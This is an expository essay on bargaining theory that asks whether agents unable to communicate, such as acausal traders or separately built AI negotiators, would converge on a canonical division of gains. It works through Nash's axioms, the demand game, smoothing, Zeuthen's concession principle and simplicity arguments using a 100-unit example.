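# Whether a canonical bargaining solution exists for agents who cannot negotiate

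## Dividing gains without a chance to negotiate

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory about two parties who can both gain by cooperating but want to share the gain differently, such as an employer and a union settling a wage, or two states drawing up a trade treaty. Such parties normally settle the division by talking. A smaller, more speculative literature is about whether two agents who cannot talk, and can only reason about each other, would still arrive at the same division.

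Suppose two agents, A and B, can divide 100 units of a resource. A values every unit equally, so its utility is x, the number of units it gets. B gets the other 100 − x units, and its utility is the square root of that number, so each additional unit matters less to B than the one before. If they fail to agree, both get 0. Any division that gives each of them something is better for both than failure, but A wants x to be high, B wants it to be low, and neither can send the other a message.

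Utility here is a number that represents what an agent prefers, including among gambles. Because B's utility is the square root of the units it receives, B would be equally happy with 25 units for certain (utility 5) and a fair coin toss between all 100 units and none (half of 10 plus half of 0). A would need 50 units for certain to give up the same toss. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took this notion of utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and noted that an agent's preferences do not determine the scale's unit or zero point. If u represents the preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a. We could multiply B's utility by ten without changing any choice B would make, but an even split, which gave A 50 and B about 7 on the original scale, would now give B about 71. We therefore cannot tell from the numbers alone which agent does better out of an even split,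 and anyone who wants to compare or add the two utilities has to find a common scale somewhere else.

Each division produces a pair of utilities, A's first. The even split gives (50, 7.07), and a 75–25 division gives (75, 5). The feasible set contains every pair the agents could reach, including those that leave some units unused and those that depend on a lottery. The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where neither agent can gain unless the other loses. In this example, it is the curve from (0, 10), where B takes everything, to (100, 0), where A takes everything, and it consists of exactly the divisions that use all 100 units. Lotteries do not help here. Tossing a coin for all 100 units gives expected utilities of (50, 5), while the 75–25 division gives B the same 5 and A 25 more.

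The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the agents get if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). A feasible set and a disagreement point make up a bargaining problem, and a bargaining solution is a rule that assigns one feasible outcome to every such problem. "Give A 60 units" is not a solution, because it does not specify an outcome for agents with other tastes or a different stock of goods. The best-known rule is the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point. Several other rules pick different points on the curve. A canonical solution would be one that all sufficiently capable agents reach by reasoning alone.

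Economists long doubted that theory could pick out any particular division of the gains. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, they tended to attribute the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability", and even von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it must depend on psychological facts outside the model. Nash instead assumed two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's tastes, and asked how much each should expect to get. He also assumed that the two would then agree to the outcome they expected. Agents who cannot communicate cannot make that agreement, so each has to act on its own estimate of what the other will do.

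In the 100-unit example, the disagreement point is (0, 0) by stipulation, and most of the arguments about which division to choose also take the disagreement point as given. This is a real simplification. Treutlein (2023) makes it for most of his analysis in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, but he points out that when no actual bargaining takes place, it is unclear what "no agreement" would consist of.

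### The demand game

The demand game, which Nash introduced in 1953, is the standard model for agents who must each commit without hearing from the other. Both agents state a demand at the same time. If the demands are jointly feasible, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, each gets its payoff at the disagreement point. If there are 100 units to divide and the disagreement point is zero for both, demands of 60 and 40 succeed, but demands of 60 and 41 leave both agents with nothing.

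Analysis of a game usually starts by looking for its Nash equilibria, which are distinct from the Nash solution. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Demands of 60 for A and 40 for B are an equilibrium. If A raises its demand to 61, the total comes to 101 and A gets nothing. If A lowers it to 59, A gets only 59. The same reasoning applies to B.

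The same argument works for 50–50, 90–10 and even 99–1, where B settles for a single unit because A's demand of 99 leaves no more. B's square root makes no difference, since the argument requires only that each agent prefer more units to fewer. Binmore and colleagues state the general result that every point on the Pareto frontier where neither agent falls below the disagreement point is an equilibrium of the demand game.

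There are also bad equilibria. If both agents demand all 100 units, both get nothing, and neither can gain by changing only its own demand, because the other's demand leaves nothing to claim. Demands that add up to less than 100 are not in equilibrium, since either agent could have claimed the remainder.

A's best demand is 100 minus whatever B demands, and B's best demand is 100 minus whatever A demands. These are the same equation, and every exact division of the 100 units solves it. Telling A that B is rational, that B knows A is rational, and so on, does not add another equation. A learns only that B will make its best reply to what it expects from A, which is what A was already trying to work out.

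This problem differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Those players know what cooperation consists of but are tempted to defect. A and B may have no such temptation. Each wants a deal but has no way of knowing which one to choose. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) argues that research on cooperation between learning systems has concentrated on games like the prisoner's dilemma, with one salient way to cooperate, and that many real situations have several ways to cooperate, about which the parties disagree.

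Game theorists have often added features to the demand game. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises the risk of breakdown. The side with the bigger share has more to lose and so less reason to be tough, and the equilibrium is an even split. Additions like this can yield a single answer, but agents who have never been in contact would still face a coordination problem, because both would need to have the same addition in mind.

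### What negotiation normally supplies

Negotiation supplies some of the missing structure. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, the best known, two players take turns making offers, and each refusal delays agreement by a round. Suppose both players value every unit equally, as A does, and the 100 units lose a tenth of their worth to each player with every round of delay. The player who goes first then keeps about 52.6 units and offers 47.4. The other accepts because refusing would only let it propose the same split in its own favor a round later, and 52.6 units then are worth the same as 47.4 now. This is the only possible division if the players ignore threats that a player would be worse off carrying out.

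It is the cost of waiting that does the selecting here. Binmore and colleagues show that a more patient player gets a larger share, and that with equal patience the split approaches 50–50 as the rounds get shorter. Agents who each make one silent demand have no rounds and no delay, so this kind of pressure has nothing to work on. (Turn-taking is no guarantee of a unique answer, either. Binmore and colleagues give the case of a dollar that the players can split only into whole cents. If the players are patient enough, every division is again an equilibrium.)

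Agents also learn from offers and refusals. If B turns down 45 units, A learns something about how B sees the situation. Nash could ignore this because he assumed each party fully knew the other's tastes from the start. Agents who never exchange offers must either start with this knowledge or infer it, and any mistake in the inference goes uncorrected.

The most important thing agents lose when they cannot negotiate is probably the chance to correct mismatched demands. Suppose A demands 65 of 100 units and B demands 40. If they could negotiate, they would discover that their demands exceeded the total by five, and one of them would give way or they would split the difference. In the demand game, both get nothing. Cautious demands can also be wasteful. If A demands 55 and B demands 40, both demands succeed, but five units go to nobody.

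Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes the same predicament using two parachutists who land in different places with identical maps and need to find each other. If the map shows a single house, both may walk to it, because each expects the other to expect to meet there. The house is what game theorists now call a Schelling point. If the two dislike walking, whoever landed closer does better, and the other cannot object because "without communication, there is no counterproposal that can be made." Even if they landed side by side, far from the house, both may still walk to it. So agents who coordinate in silence can end up with an outcome that both would have rejected if they could talk.

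The demand game is more realistic in one respect when the agents cannot communicate. The game assumes that both sides can commit to a final demand. Schelling doubted that people can often do this, since someone who announces a last offer can usually make another. But an agent that learns of the other's demand only after acting, or never learns of it, cannot back down even if it wants to. It also cannot announce a firm demand to intimidate the other agent, who would not hear it.

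### Where the question is live

Agents with no contact could still have gains to divide, as an example from Treutlein shows. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend units on either agent's goals. Alice's utility rises linearly with the total spent on her goals. Bob's has diminishing returns, separately for each agent's spending on his goals: s units from either agent add the square root of 2s to his utility. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If Alice instead spends 2 of her units on Bob's goals and Bob spends 3 of his on hers, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4. Both are better off, even though no resource has moved from one place to the other. If Alice spends 1.5 units on Bob's goals and Bob spends 3.5 on hers, Alice gets 12 and Bob gets about 3.46, so both are again better off than if they spent only on their own goals.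 Both arrangements lie on the Pareto frontier, but Alice prefers the second and Bob prefers the first.

Acausal trade, one setting with this structure, is cooperation between agents who never interact, each acting on what it infers about the other's reasoning. In *Gems from the Wiki*, Fox describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, perhaps without direct evidence that the other exists. The LessWrong wiki points out that such agents cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. Instead, each expects the other to foresee whether it will cooperate, and to respond in kind. In the most discussed version, the agents make these predictions by simulating each other. This takes a great deal of intelligence and computing power, and Treutlein thinks it is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. The EA Forum's reference entry, *Acausal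 trade*, calls the whole idea speculative, which seems fair.

The idea grew out of what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the view that agents who reason alike should choose as if choosing for all of them. In Hofstadter's example, twenty players who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion-dollar prize, and a player gets it only if nobody else asks. If all of them reason alike, the best rule is for each to ask with probability one in twenty, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that somebody wins. This works because the players are in identical positions. A and B are in different positions, since one has linear utility and the other has square-root utility. Even if they reason in exactly the same way, choosing as if for both does not yet determine how many units each should demand.

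Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, is closely related but does not involve simulation. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two very similar agents. Some decision theorists hold that one should cooperate in this case because doing so makes it more likely that the other does. Oesterheld also claims that the universe is very large and so probably contains distant civilisations that reason much as we do. By taking their values into account, we make it more likely that they take ours into account. His *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* says that nobody needs to check what the others did, and that whoever receives help need not return it. X may help Y even if Y can do nothing for X, because agents who can help X are reasoning the same way about their own cases.

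ECL requires agents who reason alike, so that one agent's choice is evidence of another's, but who want different things. As Treutlein notes, agents who are certain that everyone shares their values have nothing to trade. He shows that the cooperators reach the Pareto frontier only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, so each must arrive at the same weights independently. This is his main reason for treating ECL as a bargaining problem even though the agents don't bargain. He acknowledges that the fit is poor, because in a bargaining problem either everyone agrees or cooperation fails entirely, whereas in ECL a subgroup could settle on its own terms. The field is small, and according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL, the topic is not currently one of the institute's research priorities.

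A more realistic case is that of AI systems that different developers build separately and deploy without prior contact. Stastny and colleagues consider two companies that each train a system to negotiate on their behalf. Each company may build in its own view of what makes a deal fair, and the two views may be incompatible, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement. These systems eventually meet and can watch each other's moves, so their position is less extreme than that of A and B. But their developers have no chance to agree beforehand on the standard the systems will apply. If each system rejects anything below the share that its own standard prescribes, the two are in effect playing a demand game that their developers set up months before.

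### Three things "canonical" could mean

The claim that a canonical solution exists might mean that rationality requires a particular division. If that division gives B 40 units, and B expects A to be rational but still demands 50, then B has made a mistake, in the way that someone can make a mistake in a proof. It would be a mistake no matter how many other agents made it, so a survey of what agents actually demand could not directly refute the claim.

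A different claim is that capable agents of independent origin would all reach the same solution, whether or not the alternatives are irrational. They might all settle on it because it is the simplest, for example. This is an empirical prediction. If two groups of capable agents developed separately and settled on different rules, that would count heavily against it. The prediction also doesn't follow automatically from a requirement of rationality. If B has good reason to think that A will wrongly demand 70, B does better to demand 30 than to insist on the 40 that correct reasoning would have given it.

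The most modest claim is that agents who already reason alike would share a solution. Treutlein finds it plausible that if humans adopt some parsimonious solution, other agents similar to them will do the same. This falls short of a canonical solution, which all sufficiently capable agents would have to reach, but it is much easier to believe. An exact copy of A's reasoning will endorse whatever rule A endorses, good or bad, so agreement among near-copies is no evidence that the rule has any special merit. Such agreement may be enough for ECL, which was only meant to work between similar agents. It gives much less reason to expect agreement between two AI systems from rival developers, or between acausal traders whose minds have nothing in common. Each could belong to a large population with a settled rule, and the two could still make incompatible demands, such as 65 and 40.

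## The case that rationality alone picks one division

If rationality requires a particular division, it should be possible to state conditions that every rational division must meet and show that only one division meets them. Nash took this approach in 1950. He started from the view that every game should have a value for each player, a number for how much the chance to play is worth. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had found such values only for two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. To extend the idea to bargaining, Nash set out four conditions, or axioms, that a solution should meet.

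### Nash's axioms

Pareto efficiency requires the outcome to lie on the Pareto frontier. Nash argues that each party wants as much utility as it can get from the final bargain, so they have no reason to settle for one outcome if another feasible outcome would be better for both.

The symmetry axiom requires that both agents get the same utility when the problem looks the same from both sides. Nash presents it as an expression of equal bargaining skill. The reasoning is presumably that if neither the problem nor the agents' abilities give one side an advantage, nothing else could explain an unequal result. It is disputed whether rationality requires an equal result in such cases.

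Scale invariance requires that the outcome not depend on the unit or zero point of each agent's utility scale. Nash does not list it as an axiom, because the unit and zero point are arbitrary in his theory of utility. A scale-invariant rule therefore cannot take account of who gains more. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter their possessions without money, and the solution has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but this doesn't show that Bill gained more.

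Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that removing options the agents did not choose not change the outcome. Nash admits that this axiom is more complicated than the others. If two rational people would settle on some outcome from a wide range of options, they should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the options they would not choose. The narrower problem that remains should then have the same outcome. Some rival solutions drop this axiom.

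### Why only one rule satisfies them

Nash proved that the only rule satisfying all four axioms is the one that maximises the product of the two agents' gains. The proof is short, and we can follow it in the 100-unit example.

The argument starts from the feasible outcome where the product of the gains is largest. Only one outcome can have the largest product, because a coin toss between two tied outcomes would give a larger product than either. In the example, if A gets x units, the product is x√(100 − x), which peaks at x = 66.7, where A's utility is 66.7 and B's is 5.77. Scale invariance allows us to divide A's utility by 66.7 and B's by 5.77, so that this outcome becomes (1, 1). In the rescaled utilities a and b, the frontier is the curve b = √(3 − 2a), which runs from (0, 1.73) to (1.5, 0).

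Next, draw the line a + b = 2, which touches the feasible set at (1, 1). No feasible outcome lies beyond this line. Suppose one did, at (1 + s, 1 + t) with s + t greater than zero. A lottery that yields this outcome with probability p, and (1, 1) otherwise, would also be feasible. The product of its expected utilities would be 1 + p(s + t) + p²st, which is more than 1 when p is small enough. This is impossible, because the largest product of any feasible outcome is 1, at (1, 1).

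Now imagine a more generous problem, in which the agents can reach every point of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This problem looks the same from both sides, so symmetry requires a = b. Efficiency requires a + b = 2. The solution of the triangle is therefore (1, 1). (Nash himself used a large square instead of a triangle, which also covers outcomes worse than disagreement.)

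The original feasible set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so we can recover it by removing only options that the agents would not have chosen. Independence of irrelevant alternatives then keeps the solution at (1, 1). Undoing the rescaling gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3. Maximising the product satisfies all four axioms, so exactly one rule does.

The triangle used in the proof includes options that A and B never had. In it, A's utility could reach 133, although the whole stock is worth only 100 to A, and B's could reach 11.5, although its real maximum is 10. The proof applies the solution of this imaginary problem to the real one.

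| A's units | B's units | A's utility | B's utility | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 353.6 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 6.32 | 379.5 |
| 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 5.77 | 384.9 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 5 | 375 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 357.8 |

The Nash solution gives A twice as much as B because this division maximizes the product of their utilities. At an even split, moving one unit from B to A raises A's utility by 2 per cent and lowers B's by only about 1 per cent, so the product rises. It keeps rising until A has 66.7 units, where one unit is worth about 1.5 per cent to each of them. B's square-root utility also makes it more cautious about gambles than A, and the Nash solution gives the more cautious agent less. Rasmusen points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) that if B valued every unit equally, as A does, efficiency and symmetry would be enough to give 50–50.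 The other two axioms are needed for problems like this one, where the agents' utilities differ in shape.

### Slight uncertainty about what is feasible

The axioms describe an outcome that an arbitrator might impose, but they do not explain why two self-interested agents would reach it. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, tried to explain this with the demand game, in which every exact division is an equilibrium. He called this a "troublesome non-uniqueness" and proposed to resolve it by making the agents slightly unsure which demands are jointly feasible.

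Suppose A and B both believe that the stock is close to 100 units but might be a little more or less. The more they demand in total, the greater the risk of breakdown, and an extra unit demanded by either adds the same risk. But at a 50–50 split, an extra unit would raise A's utility by 2 per cent and B's by only 1 per cent. The same added risk cannot exactly offset both gains, so at least one of them wants to change its demand. They can both be content only where an extra unit would raise each one's utility by the same percentage.

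Let g(t) be the probability that a total demand of t is feasible, and let x and y be the numbers of units that A and B demand. A chooses x to maximise x·g(x + y), and B chooses y to maximise √y·g(x + y). Setting the derivatives to zero gives x = −g/g′ for A and 2y = −g/g′ for B, so A demands twice as much as B whatever the shape of g. If the agents' uncertainty about the stock is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit, A demands about 65.0 and B about 32.5, with a half-per-cent chance of breakdown. With a standard deviation of 0.1 units, they demand about 66.4 and 33.2. As the uncertainty vanishes, the demands approach the Nash solution.

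Binmore and colleagues sketch a proof of the general result. In any equilibrium with some chance of agreement, the agents' demands have the largest product of gains among all pairs of demands that are equally likely to be feasible. As the uncertainty shrinks, these demands move towards the frontier, where the Nash solution has the largest product. The result doesn't cover equilibria in which both agents demand far too much to have any chance of agreement, and these can remain after the smoothing.

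The result also requires the probability of success to fall smoothly. Suppose A and B think the stock is equally likely to be any amount between 99 and 101 units. The risk of breakdown then starts abruptly when total demands pass 99. Neither agent gains by demanding more if they are dividing 99 units and A gets at least 2 and B at least 1, so every such division is an equilibrium. The uncertainty is as slight as in the earlier example, but it rules out very few divisions.

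R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote an early game theory textbook, called Nash's argument ingenious and mathematically sound but added that "we fail to see why it is relevant." A defender can reply that real agents are never completely sure what is feasible, which seems especially true of agents who have never been in contact.

In a preliminary working paper, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, Duman and Trockel (2020) raise a more specific problem. Earlier authors had confirmed that the Nash solution passes Nash's test of stability, but apparently nobody had checked whether the other equilibria would pass a similar test. Duman and Trockel altered the test so that the same uncertainty weighs more heavily on one agent than on the other. They found that every efficient division that gives both agents something is the uniquely stable one for exactly one choice of weights. In the 100-unit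 example, the equilibria approach 50–50 if A always sees about twice as much risk of breakdown in a pair of demands as B does. Nash got his answer because he gave both agents the same uncertainty. That assumption is natural for two people looking at the same goods, but it in effect replaces the symmetry axiom with symmetry in the game.

### Who should concede

The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed an older argument in 1930, based on which of two bargainers is more afraid of breakdown. *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1956) later showed that it leads to the Nash solution.

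Suppose A proposes 80 units for itself, and B proposes that A get 50. If A accepts B's proposal, it gets 50 for certain. If it insists on its own, it gets 80 if B gives way and nothing otherwise. A is indifferent between the two when the probability of breakdown is (80 − 50)/80 = 0.375, which is A's risk limit. B would get a utility of 4.47 from A's proposal and 7.07 from its own, so its risk limit is (7.07 − 4.47)/7.07, or about 0.368. B is slightly less willing to risk breakdown, so B concedes under Zeuthen's principle.

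A little algebra connects this to Nash. B's limit is lower than A's exactly when 80 × 4.47 is greater than 50 × 7.07, which means that A's proposal has the larger product. (Binmore and colleagues print the principle the wrong way round, with the more risk-tolerant player conceding, but the conclusion they draw from it needs the version given here.)

B can concede without accepting A's whole proposal. It could raise its offer to A from 50 units to 52, which would lower A's limit to 0.35 and B's to just over 0.354. A would then have the lower limit and have to concede in turn, perhaps by reducing its demand to 79. Each concession produces a proposal with a larger product than the other side's current proposal, so the two sides move towards the division with the largest product, wherever they started.

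Harsanyi also compressed this process into two stages. The agents first play the demand game. If their demands are incompatible, they simultaneously choose whether to insist or concede. If both concede, each receives only what the other offered, and if both insist, they get the disagreement point. Under Zeuthen's principle, A can guarantee itself 66.7 units by demanding them, because any incompatible proposal from B has a smaller Nash product and B will therefore concede. B can guarantee itself 33.3 units in the same way. These guarantees add up to the entire stock, so neither agent can expect more.

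However, the second stage also has several equilibria. With proposals of 80 and 50, A insists and B concedes in one equilibrium, and B insists and A concedes in another. In a third, both choose at random, with A insisting 36.8 per cent of the time and B 37.5 per cent. This is the demand game's problem again on a smaller scale. Binmore and colleagues call the principles Harsanyi used to choose among these equilibria "semi-cooperative", which suggests that they go well beyond ordinary self-interested choice.

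A risk limit measures how much risk an agent would tolerate, not how much risk there is. If B thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that A will insist, B should insist, even though its limit is lower than A's. Zeuthen's principle requires both agents to expect the one with the lower limit to give way, even when the limits differ by less than one percentage point, as they do in this example. The principle may be a good guide to what agents would come to expect, but their rationality alone doesn't produce that expectation.

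In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a theory meant to pick one equilibrium in any game. In unanimity games, where both players name an outcome at the same time and get it only if they name the same one, the theory selects the outcome with the largest Nash product.

Suppose A and B must each name either 80–20 or 50–50. A does better to name 80–20 if it puts the chance that B will do so above 50/130, or about 38.5 per cent. B's threshold for naming 80–20 is 61.3 per cent. These thresholds add up to 99.7 per cent, while those for 50–50 add up to 100.3 per cent. The parties together need slightly less confidence to name 80–20, so Harsanyi and Selten say that it risk-dominates 50–50. For any two divisions, this comparison favours the one with the larger product, so the Nash solution risk-dominates every other division. The comparison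 gives A's and B's confidence equal weight, so here too equal treatment of the parties is an assumption.

### The argument from a complete theory of rationality

These derivations start from different assumptions, but they all reflect a conviction that there must be an answer for rational agents to find. The reasoning starts by supposing that there is a complete theory of rationality, which specifies what a rational agent should do in any situation. Sufficiently capable agents could all work out this theory and would know that the others could too, so A and B would each know what it recommends to the other. If the theory recommended that A demand 60 and B demand 50, either agent could do better by ignoring it. Recommending that both demand everything would be consistent, but it would be odd for a theory of rationality to lead its followers to waste the whole stock. So the theory must recommend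 one exact division. Nash's axioms then help to identify it, since the recommendation should not depend on arbitrary units or on which agent we call A.

Nash reasoned this way in his 1950 doctoral thesis to defend the idea of equilibrium. He thought that a rational prediction of how people will play a game should be unique, and that the players should be able to deduce it without this giving them a reason to act differently. The argument has force because rejecting it seems to mean accepting that two perfectly rational agents with the same information could lose 100 units because rationality did not single out one division.

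The economist Robert Sugden and others have replied that this argument assumes the uniqueness it is supposed to prove. A theory could be complete, in that it classifies every option in every situation as rational or irrational, and still classify many demands as rational, just as it would presumably allow a shopper to take either of two identical tins of soup. It yields a single division only if it leaves exactly one rational option, which is the point in dispute. We have little reason to think such a theory exists just because it would be useful.

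Nash's 1950 paper has the same gap. He looked for a rule that assigns one outcome to each problem because he held that games should have values. His theorem identifies the only such rule that can satisfy his axioms, but it does not show that rational agents must follow a rule of this kind.

A theory of rationality can also give unique advice without picking a unique division. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road in a country with no traffic rules. They will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. If left and right are alike in every relevant respect, the theory provides no basis for recommending one over the other. It could prescribe that each driver toss a coin, which is definite advice, but drivers who follow it would collide half the time.

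A defender of the Nash solution can answer that divisions, unlike left and right, differ in ways both agents can identify, and that only one division maximises the product of the gains. But only one division gives both agents the same number of units, and another is the only one that gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. The defender still has to show that rationality requires agents to choose the division that maximises the product.

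People who favour the Nash solution disagree with one another, which is some evidence that the complete theory is not yet in sight. Binmore and colleagues study bargainers who have an outside option, such as a deal with somebody else. In their model of alternating offers, the option makes no difference unless it is worth more than the bargainer would have got without it. They report that Harsanyi and Selten reach strikingly different conclusions about outside options in their book, and they call this worrying, although the two models are not strictly comparable.

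### What remains when nobody can make an offer

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) bases its theory on the assumption that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with anyone. Agents who cannot exchange offers are in this position, so arguments that rely on the parties reaching an agreement do not apply to them directly.

Nash's reasons for two of the axioms assume that the agents can communicate. The first axiom is efficiency. Silent agents may be stuck with an inefficient outcome because they could improve on it only by changing their behaviour together. Rasmusen mentions an equilibrium of the demand game in which both players choose at random between demanding 30 and demanding 70. If both value every unit equally, each demands 70 four times out of seven, the average payoff is 30, and about a third of the attempts end in breakdown. An even split would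 be much better for both, but neither can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The second axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives, for which Nash relied on the parties' willingness to agree beforehand which options to ignore. Silent agents can't do that either. The theorem still holds, but anyone who applies it to silent agents has to defend the axioms afresh, as conditions on the theory that both agents use.

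A and B cannot make the offers that Zeuthen's series of concessions requires, but each could imagine them. Since the imagined negotiation ends at the Nash solution wherever it starts, they would make compatible demands. They could also imagine alternating offers in which each refusal brings a small risk that negotiations end for good. Binmore and colleagues show that as this risk shrinks, the outcome also approaches the Nash solution. The agreement between two such different procedures is somewhat encouraging.

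Other bargaining procedures lead to different divisions. Rubinstein's model favours the more patient player. Binmore and colleagues also describe a procedure by Hervé Moulin in which the players first bid for the right to make the opening proposal. It leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, where each agent gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Binmore and colleagues doubt that this counts as bargaining in the usual sense, but agents who only imagine a negotiation could still use it. A and B would have to choose the same procedure without consulting each other.

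Another approach treats the problem as two separate decisions under uncertainty. Suppose A thinks B's demand, measured in B's utility, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to B's maximum of 10. The chance that a demand of x succeeds is then √(100 − x)/10, and A does best to demand 66.7. If B makes the corresponding assumption about A's demand, B does best to demand 33.3. These demands form the Nash solution, reached without communication or any appeal to fairness. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization*, derives the solution as a one-shot decision of this general type, from three axioms about how the players form their beliefs.

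But these beliefs are false. A expects B's demand to be spread over the whole range, when B is certain to demand 33.3. Rasmusen makes this complaint about an earlier model by Alvin Roth, in which the players reach the product solution but hold inconsistent beliefs. An agent that knows almost nothing about the other might reasonably hold such beliefs, but it is hard to attribute them to capable agents who can reconstruct each other's reasoning.

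The smoothed demand game and Harsanyi and Selten's unanimity game fit silent agents best, because in both the agents move once, at the same time, without hearing from each other. When the uncertainty in the smoothed game is normally distributed, mutual knowledge of rationality narrows the possible demands further than it could in the original game. Each step of reasoning about what a rational opponent might do rules out some demands, until only one pair is left.

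But the steps are very small. With a standard deviation of one unit, if A expects B to demand 50, A's best demand is about 47.6, and B's best reply to that is about 49.7. This full round of reasoning moves B only 0.3 units towards its Nash share, and B would need well over a hundred such rounds to get within one unit of it. An agent that knows some mathematics can calculate the equilibrium directly, but it should demand 65 only if it is confident that the other agent has done the same calculation with the same uncertainty. Against an opponent who demands 50, a demand of 65 almost certainly ends in breakdown.

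## The case that capable agents would converge on the simplest solution

Schelling's parachutists could expect to meet at the house because it was the only one on both maps, even though rationality didn't require them to go there. A weaker case for a canonical solution works the same way. Perhaps rationality permits many divisions of the 100 units, but one stands out to any capable agent trying to match the other's choice, and A and B both choose it for that reason.

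The parachutists had identical maps, but agents who have never been in contact share no history or customs, so whatever makes a division stand out has to be something that agents of any origin would notice. The usual suggestion is simplicity. Supporters add that theorists have repeatedly reached the Nash solution by different arguments, and that agents who reason alike will apply the same rule, whatever it is.

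### Simplicity as a meeting place

Treutlein makes the argument from simplicity for ECL, where an agent cooperates because its choice is evidence of what similar agents choose. If an agent adopted a rule with a dozen special clauses, even a very similar agent would probably write different clauses, so the first agent's choice would be little evidence of the other's. Treutlein concludes that only a simple rule could provide such evidence, and he thinks a rule is more likely to do so if it follows from plausible axioms. He also expects other agents, other things being equal, to find the rules economists have already found. In a footnote, he calls this argument informal. It assumes that if one agent looks for plausible axioms and finds some, the other will look too and find the same ones. He describes this assumption as a judgement of psychological plausibility.

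His preferred rule is the Nash solution, and the rival he takes most seriously is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. For two agents, both rules satisfy efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, and their characterizations differ in only one axiom. The Nash solution adds independence of irrelevant alternatives, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution adds a monotonicity axiom, roughly that an agent whose options improve should not end up with less.

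Treutlein thinks the Nash solution has the advantage when there are more than two agents. An axiom by the economist Terje Lensberg can then replace independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that if a third agent, C, keeps its agreed payoff while A and B renegotiate the rest, A and B end up with the same payoffs as before. The Nash solution meets this condition because maximizing the product of all three gains also maximizes the product of A's and B's gains with C's gain fixed. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Treutlein cites three extra axioms, which he finds much more contrived.

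He also objects on the merits. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have exactly the same goals, agent 3 has different ones, and together they can produce one extra unit of utility. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half of it to the shared goals and half to agent 3's. The Nash solution gives two-thirds to the shared goals, because that gain counts twice in the product it maximizes. This matters for ECL, where a great many agents might share a value system. But this argument concerns which rule is better, and agents who disagree about whether the number of agents sharing a goal should matter would not all accept it.

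Treutlein's last evidence is that Google Scholar searches consistently found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on its rival. He admits that this could be a founder's effect, since Nash published first and has the more prominent name. He still thinks it reasonable to expect that agents in many places would first discover a rule as simple as maximising a product. That is a fair guess, but it extrapolates from a single intellectual history, and people were presumably splitting goods into equal shares long before anyone multiplied utilities.

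Simplicity does help with a problem for the stronger case. Duman and Trockel found that every efficient division which gives both agents something is uniquely stable for some weighting of the risk. Similarly, Treutlein reports that without symmetry the axioms allow any rule that maximises a weighted product, with each agent's gain raised to its own power. To use weights of 0.55 and 0.45, two strangers would both have to guess those numbers and which agent gets the larger one. Equal weights require neither guess, so a defender of simplicity can recommend them without claiming that unequal weights are irrational.

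### Incentives to keep to a shared standard

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2013) considers two agents who can read each other's source code and play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose one agent insists on defecting once while the other cooperates throughout, scoring 14 and leaving the other with 9. Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should refuse this deal, even though 9 is better than 8, because an agent known to accept such deals would be offered nothing else.

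Yudkowsky suggests that agents accept less than they consider fair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair deal. An agent that tilts its idea of fairness in its own favour then loses, and one that loosens its standard invites exploitation. He argues that this gives everyone an incentive to obey "the Galactic Schelling Point", a standard of fairness that agents anywhere would expect of one another.

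These incentives could sustain a standard that agents already share, but they do not determine which standard that is. If nearly everyone thought 60–40 was fair, an agent that departed from it would do worse. Yudkowsky grants that there is no canonical way to split utilities evenly, and he assumes a "magical" solution that identifies the fair outcome.

Even a standard that most agents share may be vulnerable. One commenter on the post imagines a population in which most agents insist on the standard but a few will accept something worse. If the majority does not penalise departures heavily enough, an agent can gain by adopting a more selfish standard and exploiting those few. When two of these selfish agents meet, they destroy much of the value they could have shared.

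### Several routes to one formula

*Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) surveys a research agenda that Nash proposed in 1953 to bridge cooperative and non-cooperative game theory. In bargaining, this means looking for games in which self-interested players reach an outcome that the axioms also select.

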